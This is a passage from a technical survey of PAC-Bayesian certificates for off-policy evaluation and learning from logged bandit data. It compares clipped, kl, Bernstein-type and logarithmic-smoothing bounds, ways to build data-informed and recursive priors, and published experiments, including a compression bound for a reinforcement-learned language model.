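which is positive when the clipped actions earn less than c. Take a rule that always chooses an action with propensity 0.1 and a true value of 0.1. With τ = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the estimate has an expectation of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.3, three times the true value. Sakhi and colleagues repair this by subtracting the largest bias that non-negative rewards allow, which is c times the average fraction that clipping removes. For this rule the correction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the corrected expectation is 0.05. Calculating the correction requires the logging policy's probabilities for all actions in every recorded context.

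### Using the mean as well as the range

Hoeffding's lemma allows for the worst case, in which half of the terms are 0, half are 10 and the variance is 25. But terms between 0 and 10 with an average of 0.5 have a variance of at most 0.5 × 9.5 = 4.75. The kl bound exploits this difference. For two numbers p and q between 0 and 1, define

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ),

the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

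kl( V̂(Q)/B ‖ V(Q)/B ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The proof follows the basic one. For each fixed rule, the expectation of exp(n · kl) is at most 2√n, which is the source of the extra factor in the logarithm. The certificate is the smallest V that satisfies the inequality, which the analyst finds numerically. For the service, V̂/B is 0.05 and the right side is 13.3/10,000. The smallest V/B that satisfies the inequality is 0.0396, so the certificate is 0.396, compared with 0.30 from the basic bound and just below the current policy's 0.40.

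Catoni's bound expresses the same result with an explicit temperature. Sakhi and colleagues adapt it to clipped weights, with λ now on a per-record scale. For rewards it reads

V(Q) ≥ [ exp( λτV̂(Q) − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) )/n ) − 1 ] / ( τ( e^λ − 1 ) ),

for every positive λ. The best λ gives exactly the kl certificate. No λ has to be fixed in advance, because the term ln(2√n), or 5.3 nats for 10,000 records, pays for all of them.

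The kl bound's improvement over the basic bound grows with B. When V̂ is small relative to B, the kl deduction grows roughly with √B, while the basic deduction grows with B. If the service's smallest propensity were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the basic deduction would be 2.0, making the basic certificate useless, but the kl certificate would still be 0.22.

In 2019, London and Sandler motivated their learning method with an older bound, a relaxation of the kl inequality that works well when the loss is near zero. In a log with importance weights, the rescaled loss is 1 − V̂/B, or 0.95 for the service, which is close to one. At that loss, the relaxation allows for about twenty times as much variance as the kl inequality does. Sakhi and colleagues state a slightly tightened version and prove that Catoni's bound is never worse. On the service's log, the tightened version gives a vacuous bound of −0.03.

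### Does the deduction shrink like 1/n?

Sakhi and colleagues also describe the deduction in Catoni's bound as shrinking in proportion to KL/(τn), much faster than the usual 1/√n. Their derivation fixes λ at 1/50 and simplifies the bound to

V ≥ 0.990 V̂ − 49.5 ( KL + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (τn).

The last term shrinks like 1/n, apart from the logarithm. Treating the factor 0.990 as 1 ignores one per cent of V̂, which doesn't shrink as n grows. The table compares this version with the kl bound for the service's policy, keeping V̂ at 0.50 and changing only the number of records.

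| Records | Deduction, kl bound | Deduction, λ = 1/50 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.104 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.026 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0051 | 0.0027 |

With a fixed λ, the deduction settles near 0.005 however much data arrives. With the best λ, it falls by a factor of roughly nine for each hundredfold increase in data, which is the 1/√n rate with a small loss from the logarithm. For a small gap between p and q, kl(p‖q) is close to (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), so the deduction is approximately

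√( 2 V̂ (B − V̂) ( KL + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n ).

The square root would disappear only if V̂ were close to B, and it cannot stay there when B is 10 and no policy can earn more than 1. Sakhi and colleagues make the same objection to the fast rate of the older bound. Their theorem that Catoni's bound is tighter still holds because it doesn't depend on the 1/n description.

### Bernstein-type bounds

Bernstein-type bounds replace most of the dependence on the range with a variance. If a random term X exceeds its mean by at most b, then

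E exp( t(X − E X) ) ≤ exp( t² g(tb) Var(X) ), with g(u) = ( e^u − 1 − u ) / u².

Here t is a temperature per record and takes the place of λ/n in the basic bound. The range now affects the bound only through g, which is close to 1/2 when tb is small. With t = 0.02 and b = 10, g is 0.54.

The difficulty is that the variance is unknown. Sakhi and colleagues bound it with a quantity that needs no rewards: the average over the recorded contexts of

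Σₐ π(a|x) b(a|x) / max( b(a|x), τ )²,

multiplied by the largest possible value of (r − c)². If the logging policy gives probability 0.9 to the action that the new policy always takes, the sum is about 1.1. Under uniform logging over ten actions, with τ = 0.1, it is 10 for every policy. With c = 1/2 the smaller multiplier can more than make up for the bias correction.

Their theorem also needs a separate term for the variation between contexts, √( ( KL + ln(4√n/δ) )/(2n) ). For the service, this term is 0.026 however well the two policies agree. With uniform logging, an estimate of 0.50 and a well-chosen temperature fixed in advance, the whole bound is 0.339 for c = 0 and 0.406 for c = 1/2. The second figure is above 0.40 even in the setting that suits the bound least.

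### Logarithmic smoothing

A certificate fails when V̂ is too high, which with importance weights is usually because of a few very large terms. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* replaces each weighted reward wr with ln(1 + t w r)/t, where t is again a temperature per record fixed in advance. This hardly changes small terms, but large ones grow only logarithmically, so no upper limit is needed.

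The proof is short and uses the same product as Haddouche and Sakhi's online bound. For a fixed rule θ, the product over all n records of

( 1 + t wᵢ rᵢ ) / ( 1 + t V(θ) )

has expectation 1. For a single batch, Markov's inequality is enough in place of Ville's, and the change of measure gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q at once,

n · (average over Q of ln(1 + tV(θ))) ≥ (average over Q of Σᵢ ln(1 + t wᵢrᵢ)) − C.

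By Jensen's inequality the average of ln(1 + tV(θ)) is at most ln(1 + tV(Q)). Writing V̂ₜ(Q) for the average smoothed reward and solving for V(Q) gives

V(Q) ≥ [ exp( t V̂ₜ(Q) − C/n ) − 1 ] / t ≥ V̂ₜ(Q) − C/(tn).

The proof does not assume an upper limit on the weights, so the bound holds even if some propensities are arbitrarily small. The bound is also easy to compute. Each deterministic rule either matches the logged action or does not, so the smoothed estimate for the Gibbs policy is the average of π(aᵢ|xᵢ) · ln(1 + t rᵢ/b(aᵢ|xᵢ))/t.

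Suppose the service's logging policy chose uniformly among ten actions, and take t = 0.02. A reward on a record with propensity 0.1 then counts as 9.1 instead of 10, which lowers the estimate from 0.500 to 0.456. The term C/(tn) subtracts another 0.040, leaving 0.416. The exponential form gives a slightly better bound of 0.418. This is the least favourable case for an estimate of 0.50 with weights up to 10, because the logarithm reduces one large term more than several small ones with the same total.

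In this case the bound coincides with Catoni's for a single λ fixed in advance. Catoni's formula in effect replaces the curve ln(1 + tx) with the straight line that joins its values at 0 and B. The curve lies above the line between 0 and B, so the logarithmic bound is at least as good for any logged data, and better whenever some terms fall strictly between those endpoints. The figures of 0.418 and 0.396 differ only because the kl bound covers every λ at once. If the analyst chooses t from a grid of seven values and adds ln 7 to C, the logarithmic certificate is about 0.408.

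The curve improves the certificate for the log used in the clipping table, where most of the rewards came from actions with propensity 0.5. The kl bound still gives 0.396 because it depends only on V̂ and B. The logarithmic bound rises to 0.445 with t = 0.02, well above the best clipped certificate of 0.38.

### Smoothing doubly robust scores

The theorems in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* require non-negative weighted rewards, and the paper leaves doubly robust scores to future work. However, the short proof extends to these scores if t is small enough. It requires the score x to have expectation V for each fixed rule, and 1 + tx to be positive for every score. When no propensity is below 0.1, the scores are at least −9, so any t below 1/9 works. The upper end of the range still does not matter. As before, the analyst must fit the reward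 model on separate records or include its parameters in θ.

The rule from the earlier comparison of estimators, which has a value of 0.40 under uniform logging, shows how much this matters. Suppose C is still 8.0 and the log reproduces the true frequencies exactly, so both estimates are 0.40.

| Estimator | Variance of one term | Basic bound | Logarithmic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 3.84 | 0.20 | 0.326 |
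| Doubly robust, exact model | 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.349 |

Under the logarithmic bound, the doubly robust certificate becomes the higher of the two, because the amount this bound subtracts depends mainly on the variance. An exact model is the best case for the doubly robust certificate, and a poor model could make it the lower one again.

### Other ways to shrink the weights

*Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) compares clipping with three smoother schemes. Exponential smoothing divides by the propensity raised to a power α between 0 and 1. Implicit exploration (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini) adds a constant γ to the propensity. Harmonic weights replace w with w/((1 − s)w + s) for some s between 0 and 1. The table shows how much a reward of 1 counts when a deterministic rule matches the logged action, and includes logarithmic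 smoothing for comparison.

| Propensity | Plain | Clipped, τ = 0.02 | Exponential, α = 0.9 | Implicit exploration, γ = 0.01 | Logarithmic, t = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 63 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 50 | 501 | 91 | 152 |

All the schemes in the table lower the weights, so with non-negative rewards they bias the estimate downward, as clipping does. Exponential smoothing greatly reduces the weights of moderately rare actions but still leaves large weights on the rarest ones. For the service under uniform logging, α = 0.9 would reduce the estimate to 0.397 before any deduction, which is too low to certify an improvement.

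Since ln(1 + u) is at least u/(1 + u/2), the logarithmic bound is never worse than the implicit exploration bound with γ = t/2. The gap is small when n is large and the policy is nearly deterministic. On the service's log, the logarithmic bound is 0.418 and the implicit exploration bound is 0.415.

The inequality ln(1 + u) ≥ u − u²/2 leads to a Bernstein-type bound that uses only observed quantities:

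V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − C/(tn) − (t/2) · (average of (wr)² over the records and Q).

This bound is simpler than the earlier one from Sakhi and colleagues because it has no separate term for contexts and needs no limit on the range. Clipping each weighted reward can still raise the result, and the best cap is 1/t. At t = 0.02 the cap is 50, so the service would not clip anything. The choice of cap hardly matters here, though it can decide the outcome under a bound that uses only the range, as in the clipping example.

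For the service with uniform logging, the certificates compare as follows. All bounds except London and Sandler's bound and the kl bound use a temperature fixed in advance near its best value.

| Bound | Certificate |
|---|---|
| London and Sandler's, tightened | −0.03 |
| Basic | 0.300 |
| Aouali and colleagues, unregularised weights | 0.306 |
| Sakhi and colleagues, Bernstein-type, c = 0 | 0.339 |
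| kl, valid for every λ | 0.396 |
| Sakhi and colleagues, Bernstein-type, c = 1/2 | 0.406 |
| Observed second moment | 0.410 |
| Implicit exploration | 0.415 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.418 |

Reporting the highest of the listed bounds lowers the guaranteed confidence level, because each bound has its own chance of failing. It is safest to choose one bound in advance. The figure for c = 1/2 assumes that the control-variate estimate is also 0.50.

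### Experiments with the bounds

In 2023 it was unclear whether any of these bounds was tight enough to guarantee an improvement from logged data alone. Sakhi and colleagues tested this on two image data sets with one correct label per item, FashionMNIST and EMNIST-b, and two data sets that allow several, NUS-WIDE-128 and Mediamill. They trained a logging policy on 5 per cent of the training data and used it to choose labels for the rest, with a reward of 1 for a correct label. They rescaled the policy's scores to vary it from nearly uniform to sharply peaked. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the logging policy's parameters, τ was one divided by the number of labels, and δ was 0.05. For each bound, they then searched for the policy that gave the best value.

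London and Sandler's bound failed to guarantee an improvement in every setting, and on some data sets it was vacuous. Catoni's bound succeeded in most settings and did very well under near-uniform logging, but it sometimes failed on FashionMNIST and EMNIST-b when the logging policy was peaked. This is probably because a peaked logging policy already earns high rewards, which leaves less room for improvement, and because the kl deduction grows with V̂ while B stays at the number of labels. The Bernstein-type bound with c = 1/2 avoided these failures because its variance term falls as the new policy concentrates on actions the logging policy took often. Policies trained with tighter bounds also performed better on test data.

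*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* reports learning tests on the same four data sets, with five logging policies and ten random seeds for each, or 200 cases. The tests measured improvement as a share of the gap between the logging policy and a perfect policy. Training with the logarithmic bound guaranteed an average improvement of 26 per cent of the gap, substantially more than the earlier clipped, control-variate, exponential and implicit exploration bounds. The trained policies actually closed 37 per cent of the gap, about as much as those trained with implicit exploration, so the advantage over implicit exploration was mainly a stronger guarantee.

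The paper also reports tests of the bounds on single policies fixed in advance, which need no KL term. On a data set with 18 classes, the gap between the logarithmic bound and the true value was 36 per cent of that value with 256 records and 3.5 per cent with 16,384. The corresponding gaps were 37 and 4.1 per cent for implicit exploration, and 92 and 14 per cent for an older empirical Bernstein bound with clipping. A separate test covered 110 cases of choosing among four policies, one of which was the logging policy. Choosing the policy with the highest plain or self-normalised estimate sometimes gave a policy worse than the logging policy, but choosing by one of the lower bounds never did.

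These comparisons change the weights and the bound together, so a gain could come from either. Aouali and colleagues separated the two effects by proving one bound that applies to many kinds of modified weights. They first fixed the weights, using clipping with τ = n^(−1/4), and compared training objectives on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Policies trained with their bound achieved higher reward than those trained with the bounds of London and Sandler or of Sakhi and colleagues, except when the logging policy was close to uniform. When they instead fixed the bound and varied the weights, clipping, exponential smoothing and implicit exploration performed about equally well, and harmonic weights did somewhat worse. They concluded that the large gains an earlier paper had attributed to exponential smoothing may have come from that paper's new bound. Aouali's 2026 thesis covers both exponential smoothing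 and the unified analysis.

Those results concern the rewards of trained policies, not the values certified for them. In the comparison of weights, Aouali and colleagues also set λ to the value that minimised the bound on the data, which they acknowledge their theorem does not allow. Their bound is weak for certification. It gives the service a certificate of 0.306, hardly more than the basic bound does. It limits errors in both directions, although a certificate needs only one, and its variance term adds a worst-case second moment of 10 to the observed one of 5. An analyst can still train a policy with such a bound and certify it with the tighter logarithmic bound, which holds for every Q, however the analyst found it.

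## Building the reference prior from offline data

The service's certificates so far have assumed a KL of 5 nats. Whether an analyst can reach a KL that low depends mostly on the prior. An uninformed prior can easily give a KL in the hundreds or thousands. To improve the prior, the analyst may use any data except the certification data.

### What the prior may depend on

The basic bound holds for any prior P that is independent of the certification records, however poor P is and whatever data it was built from. Logs without propensities, logs from another season and hospital records in which unrecorded factors influenced treatment are unfit for certification, but they can inform a prior. If they produce a poor prior, the certificate becomes looser but stays valid. It therefore makes sense to build the prior from the messier records and save the clean ones for certification.

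If the new policy has the same form as the logging policy, the analyst can centre P on the logging policy's parameters. If the forms differ, or the parameters are unknown, the analyst can centre P on a policy of the new form trained to predict the logged actions on a separate set of records. A service that collects data in rounds can build P from the earlier rounds and certify on the latest. The analyst can also centre P on a model pretrained on other data. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Agoun and colleagues, 2025) presents PB-SAC, a method that moves its prior during training.

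Cloning the prior on the certification records can invalidate the certificate even though cloning uses only contexts and actions, because the importance weights depend on the actions. Suppose the logging policy picks uniformly among ten actions that all earn a reward with probability 0.4, and no context appears twice. A rule that memorises the logged action for every record has a weight of 10 on each record, so its estimated value is about 10 × 0.4 = 4. If P is concentrated on that rule, KL is zero and the basic bound gives a certificate of 3.88, although the rule's true value is 0.40.

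### The logging policy as a prior for its own log

P can be centred on the logging policy because an engineer fixed that policy before any of the records existed. The records depend on the logging policy, which chose every action in the log, but the rule only forbids P from depending on the records. As London and Sandler (2018) write in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, "the prior can generate the data".

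The argument fails if the logging policy changed in response to the log. If a site retrains its policy every night, Friday's policy depends on the records from Monday to Thursday. It is a valid prior for a certificate computed from the records from Friday onwards, but not for one computed from the whole week's records. For the whole week, the analyst would have to use the policy in place before Monday's first record.

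There is also a problem if the analyst chooses between priors by looking at the log. London and Sandler recommend a prior based on the logging policy when that policy does better than uniform choice, which they suggest checking with the logged rewards. If those rewards belong to the certification data, the choice of prior depends on them. The remedy is to give each candidate prior half the weight in a combined prior,

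P = ½P₁ + ½P₂.

Since p(θ) is at least half of p₁(θ), KL(Q‖P) is at most KL(Q‖P₁) + ln 2. The same holds for P₂, so the analyst can use whichever prior is closer to Q and add 0.7 nats. For the service under uniform logging, this lowers the logarithmic certificate from 0.418 to 0.414.

When the logging policy is unknown, London and Sandler fit it to the log and use the fitted parameters as the centre of the prior. Because this centre depends on the data, their ordinary theorem no longer applies, so they prove a second bound. Cloning the logging policy on a separate split of the data avoids the need for this second bound.

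### How wide the prior should be

Suppose P is a Gaussian with centre μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ in each of d directions, and Q is a Gaussian with centre μ and standard deviation σ. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ₀²) + (d/2) ( σ²/σ₀² − 1 − ln(σ²/σ₀²) ).

The first term penalizes moving the centre, and the second penalizes changing the width. If the widths are equal, only the first remains. For that case, the table shows the penalty for a shift of length 3.16 (the square root of 10) and the deduction in the basic bound for 10,000 records, per unit of B.

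| Standard deviation | KL | Deduction per unit of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 1.58 |

The bound in the last row is vacuous because a weighted reward can never exceed B. The same change to the same network incurs a penalty of 5 or 50,000 nats, depending on a number the analyst chose in advance.

However, a wide prior requires Q to be about as wide, which makes the deployed policy noisy. Giving Q half the prior's standard deviation adds 0.32 nats per parameter to the KL, or 318 nats for a policy with 1,000 parameters. For the same policy, a tenth of the standard deviation adds 1,808 nats, and even a 10 per cent reduction adds about 10 nats, twice the service's whole KL. The prior's width therefore largely determines how much noise the deployed policy has in its parameters. If a policy works only with noise of 0.01, a KL of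 5 nats lets its centre move by just 0.03.

The noise also affects the prior itself. London and Sandler note that a Gaussian centred on the logging policy's parameters may not reproduce the logging policy. Suppose a softmax policy chooses one of two actions with probability 0.95. If the Gaussian adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the difference between the two scores, that probability drops to about 0.80. So even when Q equals P and the KL is zero, Q can have a lower value than the policy at its centre.

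The randomness of the softmax, by contrast, adds nothing to the KL divergence. If independent Gumbel noise is added to each action's score and the action with the highest total is chosen, each action is selected with its softmax probability. London and Sandler treat this noise as part of θ, with the same distribution under P and Q, so only the Gaussian part contributes.

The analyst must choose the prior width σ₀ without using the certification data. But a combined prior that gives seven widths equal weight lets the analyst pick the best one afterwards, and adds ln 7, or 1.9 nats, to the KL term.

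### When splitting the log is worthwhile

If there are no other data, the analyst can set aside part of the log to train the prior. This lowers the KL but leaves fewer records, n, for the bound. With the best λ, the deduction per unit of B in the basic bound is √( (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ). For example, an uninformed prior might give a KL of 200 on all 10,000 records, while a prior trained on half of them might give a KL of 5 on the other half.

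| | KL | Certification records | Deduction per unit of B | Logarithmic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 200 | 10,000 | 0.101 | 0.18 |
| Half for the prior | 5 | 5,000 | 0.028 | 0.39 |

The last column assumes uniform logging over ten actions and an estimated value of 0.50. Here splitting is clearly worthwhile, though the certificate is still just below the current policy's 0.40.

Splitting the records in half tightens the basic bound only if KL + ln(1/δ) falls by more than half. For the service, which starts with a KL of 5 on the full log, the new KL would have to be below 1. There is less reason to give up records to improve a prior that is already good. Setting aside only a fifth of the records tightens the bound if KL + ln(1/δ) falls by more than a fifth.

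The split restricts only which records are used to build the prior and which are used to evaluate the bound. Q may still depend on the whole log, including the half used to build the prior.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, report that earlier researchers often got better bounds by using an uninformed prior and all the data. In the paper's image classification tests, learning the prior from half the data improved the bound only modestly. On MNIST, the upper bound on the error rate fell from 0.457 to 0.408, but the error rate on test images rose from 0.335 to 0.371.

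### Bounding the gain over a reference policy

The records that built the prior can also supply a reference rule θ*, such as the rule with the best estimate on those records. The value of the new policy then splits into two parts,

V(Q) = [ V(Q) − V(θ*) ] + V(θ*).

The analyst bounds each part on the remaining records at confidence δ/2. The second part concerns a single rule fixed independently of those records, so its bound has no KL term. The bound on the first part, the excess, has a KL term, but the excess has low variance if the two policies usually agree, because their weighted rewards then cancel.

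With importance weights, the cancellation has to be strong to be useful. Suppose the logging policy is uniform over ten actions, θ* has an estimated value of 0.48, and rules drawn from Q disagree with it in a tenth of contexts, where they earn 0.6 and θ* earns 0.4. The second moment of a term falls from 5 for the new policy's own weighted reward to 1 for the difference between its weighted reward and that of θ*. But the terms of the difference run from −10 to 10, so B doubles to 20, and the basic bound gets worse. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, makes the same point about classification, where basic PAC-Bayes bounds are "blind" to the variance and lose the advantage of working with excess losses.

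Bounding the reference and the excess separately may not help, even with a bound that takes variance into account. With 5,000 certification records and a KL of 5, the logarithmic bound gives 0.402 for the reference and −0.041 for the excess, for a total of 0.36. Bounding the new policy directly on the same records gives 0.39. The two-part method does better when KL is large and disagreement is rare. With a KL of 50 and disagreement in one context in a hundred, it gives 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the direct bound.

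### Recursive PAC-Bayes

An ordinary data-informed prior also discards information. A prior trained on 50 records and one trained on 50,000 are treated alike, because the bound contains only the number of records left over. Wu and colleagues recover some of this information by replacing the reference rule with the prior policy and scaling down its value:

V(Q) = [ V(Q) − γV(P₁) ] + γV(P₁), with γ between 0 and 1.

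They work with classification errors, but the identity is the same. Suppose we divide the log into S₁ and S₂, and let P₀ be a prior that uses neither. P₁ is a posterior with respect to P₀ and a prior with respect to Q, so the bounds for P₁ and Q may use different records.

| Quantity | May depend on | Records in its bound | Prior in its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(P₁) | S₁ | S₁ and S₂ | P₀ |
| V(Q) − γV(P₁) | S₁ and S₂ for Q, S₁ for γ | S₂ | P₁ |

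The records in S₁ now contribute to both the prior and the certificate, because P₁ may depend on the data used in its own bound. The analyst can then divide S₁ further and bound V(P₁) in the same way. With T portions, each Pₜ depends on portions 1 to t, and its bound uses portions t to T.

Each step needs a bound that is tighter when the variance is small. In classification, the excess takes only the values −γ, 0, 1 − γ and 1. Wu and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of binary variables, each indicating whether the excess reaches a given value, and apply the kl bound to each variable. Importance-weighted rewards usually take many more values, so a version for logged data would need a different bound.

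They tested the method on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with 60,000 training images each and γ = 1/2. The portions grew geometrically, from 469 images to 30,000 in the eight-step version. The table gives error rates and upper bounds on them, so lower is better.

| Prior | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion MNIST test error | Fashion MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
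| Half-split | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Half-split with excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 steps | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 steps | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 8 steps | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

With two steps, the recursive bound was much looser than the earlier excess-loss bound, although the classifier was slightly better. The recursive bound's advantage appeared with more steps, because each step halves the contribution of all earlier steps. In the eight-step run on MNIST, the first bound was 0.612, but after seven halvings it added only 0.005 to the final bound. The KL divided by the number of records also fell, from 0.031 at the second step to 0.0006 at the eighth. Each row is a separate run, so an analyst who tries several depths and reports the best bound needs a union bound over them.

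### Certificates for a predictor of returns

Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) applied these priors to reinforcement learning in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*. They used REDQ, an actor-critic algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) together with networks that predict its returns (the critics). The tasks were Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d, in which robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine learn to move. They trained five policies per task and saved each after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, calling the three stages starter, intermediate and expert.

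They then froze each saved policy and ran it for 100 episodes to collect data for the bound, and for another 100 to test it. On the first set, they trained a neural network with Gaussian weights to predict the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with each step counting 1 per cent less than the one before. P and Q are distributions over this network's weights, and the loss is its squared error.

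Tasdighi and colleagues compared four bounds: one with an uninformed prior, one with a half-split prior, and two recursive bounds, with two and six steps. The six-step version used portions of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50 episodes. Each bound had a failure probability of 0.025, plus 0.01 for randomly sampling networks from Q. They repeated the procedure five times for each policy.

In the experiments, the bounds tracked the test errors, and more closely for better-trained policies. For starter policies in Hopper, the hardest case, the correlation between bound and test error rose from 0.4 with the uninformed prior to 0.65 with six-step recursion. For the better-trained policies, the recursive bounds had correlations above 0.9 in almost every task. In Humanoid, the six-step bound was about as tight as the non-recursive bounds were with twice as many episodes.

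The sizes of the bounds are more informative about tightness than their correlation with the error, since a bound that was always ten times the error would correlate perfectly with it. The table averages the study's normalised figures for the five expert policies in each task, and lower is better.

| Task | Uninformed | Half-split | Recursive, 2 steps | Recursive, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.115 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.074 |
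| Half-Cheetah | 0.115 | 0.049 | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| Hopper | 0.188 | 0.117 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Humanoid | 0.247 | 0.206 | 0.258 | 0.244 |
| Walker2d | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.076 |

The study's main text describes deeper recursion as generally giving the tightest bounds. In these figures, six steps give tighter bounds than two, but the plain half-split prior gives a tighter bound than six-step recursion for 20 of the 25 expert policies. The evidence is therefore stronger for data-informed priors than for recursion. Recursion could also give very loose bounds for weak policies. For one starter policy in Hopper, the test error was 0.155, but the six-step bound was 2.85, compared with 1.01 for the bound with an uninformed prior.

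The theorems also assume independent data, but states within an episode are correlated. Tasdighi and colleagues kept only every third or fifth state, which reduces the correlation without removing it.

These certificates bound the error of a return predictor for a frozen policy, not the policy's return. A robot that immediately falls over and earns nothing would get an excellent certificate because its return is easy to predict. Subtracting the square root of the error bound from the average prediction gives a lower bound on the average return, but this bound is loose. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a squared-error bound of 0.06 allows the predictions to be too high by 0.24 on average. Testing the frozen policy directly is a simpler way to certify its return and needs no prior.

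### Distance between parameters and distance between actions

Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often add a KL penalty to keep the new model close to a reference model. That penalty compares the two models' probabilities for their outputs, averaged over prompts. The KL in a certificate compares distributions over parameters. The two are related by an inequality that holds for every context x:

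KL( π_Q(·|x) ‖ π_P(·|x) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P),

where π_Q and π_P are the Gibbs policies of Q and P. To see why, group the rules by the action they choose in x. The action-level divergence compares only the total probabilities of the groups. By Jensen's inequality, ignoring differences within a group can lower the divergence but never raise it. For example, suppose P is uniform over 1,000 rules, half of which choose each of two actions in x, and Q puts everything on one rule. The parameter-level KL is ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, while the action-level KL is ln 2 = 0.7.

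A certificate needs an upper bound on the parameter-level KL, which a small action-level KL does not provide. Two networks with slightly different weights may behave almost identically, but if Q puts all its mass on one and P puts all its mass on the other, KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

Substituting the action-level KL into the bound can produce a false certificate. Suppose again that a uniform logging policy chooses among ten actions, each of which earns a reward with probability 0.4, and that there are 10,000 records with distinct contexts. The new policy copies the logging policy except in the roughly 4,000 recorded contexts where the logged action earned a reward. In those contexts, it raises the logged action's probability from 0.10 to 0.15 and lowers the others equally. Its true value is still 0.40 because all actions are equally good, but its estimated value is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60.

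In each altered context the action-level KL is about 0.012 nats, so the average over the log is 0.005. With this average in place of KL(Q‖P), the basic bound gives 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48, which is well above the true value. If we instead write both policies as mixtures of rules by drawing an action independently for each context, the small divergences add up to 49 nats. The bound is then 0.60 − 0.51 = 0.09, which is correct but weak. Averaging over contexts understates the divergence because the policy has memorised a little about each of 4,000 records, and these small amounts add up.

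A penalty on the distance between parameters is closer to what the bound requires, but it is not a certificate either. London and Sandler's learning method adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the estimated loss, where θ₀ is the logging policy's parameter vector and λ is a tuning constant. Sakhi and colleagues object that tuning λ for performance means the objective is no longer a bound, and the resulting policy can be worse than the logging policy. Aouali and colleagues found that this penalty performed as well in practice as their own more elaborate heuristic. An analyst can therefore train with it, center a Gaussian of the prior's width on the learned parameters, and calculate the actual KL for the certificate.

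### A certificate for a four-billion-parameter model

A discrete prior makes it possible to certify a single network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) does this for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on generated code. Because the program can score any answer, importance weights are unnecessary, and B is 1 for rewards of 0 or 1.

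Their bound is of the compression type. They keep the pretrained model frozen and describe only the update to its weights, using a code fixed in advance. The prior is a Solomonoff prior, which gives an update h a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(h), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. No one can compute K(h), but the length ℓ of any actual description is an upper limit on it, up to a small correction. If Q is concentrated on h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), which is at most ℓ ln 2 + 2 ln ℓ. With m training prompts, a random sample of m₀ of them for evaluation, and k answers per sampled prompt, the certificate is

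V ≥ V̂ − (1 + 1/√k) √( (ℓ ln 2 + 2 ln ℓ + ln(3/δ)) / (2m) ) − √( ln(3/δ) / (2m₀) ).

Here V is the model's expected accuracy. The first deduction covers the choice of update and the randomness of the answers, and the second covers using a sample of the prompts instead of all of them.

The difficulty is making ℓ small enough. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, and put no limit on the teacher's description length. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers. The student had only 16 trainable numbers in each of 249 parts of the network, 3,984 in total. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five levels and compressed the result. The bound holds for every h at once, so the teacher's size and the search for the student add nothing to the KL.

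They used δ = 0.05, 4,096 sampled prompts and 64 answers per prompt. Putting their figures into the formula gives the deductions in the last column.

| Domain | Training prompts | Description length, bits | Total deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Database queries (Text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

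The certified accuracies were 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, and its description was on average 14,796 times shorter. Training the small student by reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered the bound by 15 points on average. When the smallest standard LoRA update replaced the 3,984 numbers, the bound was vacuous at every level of rounding.

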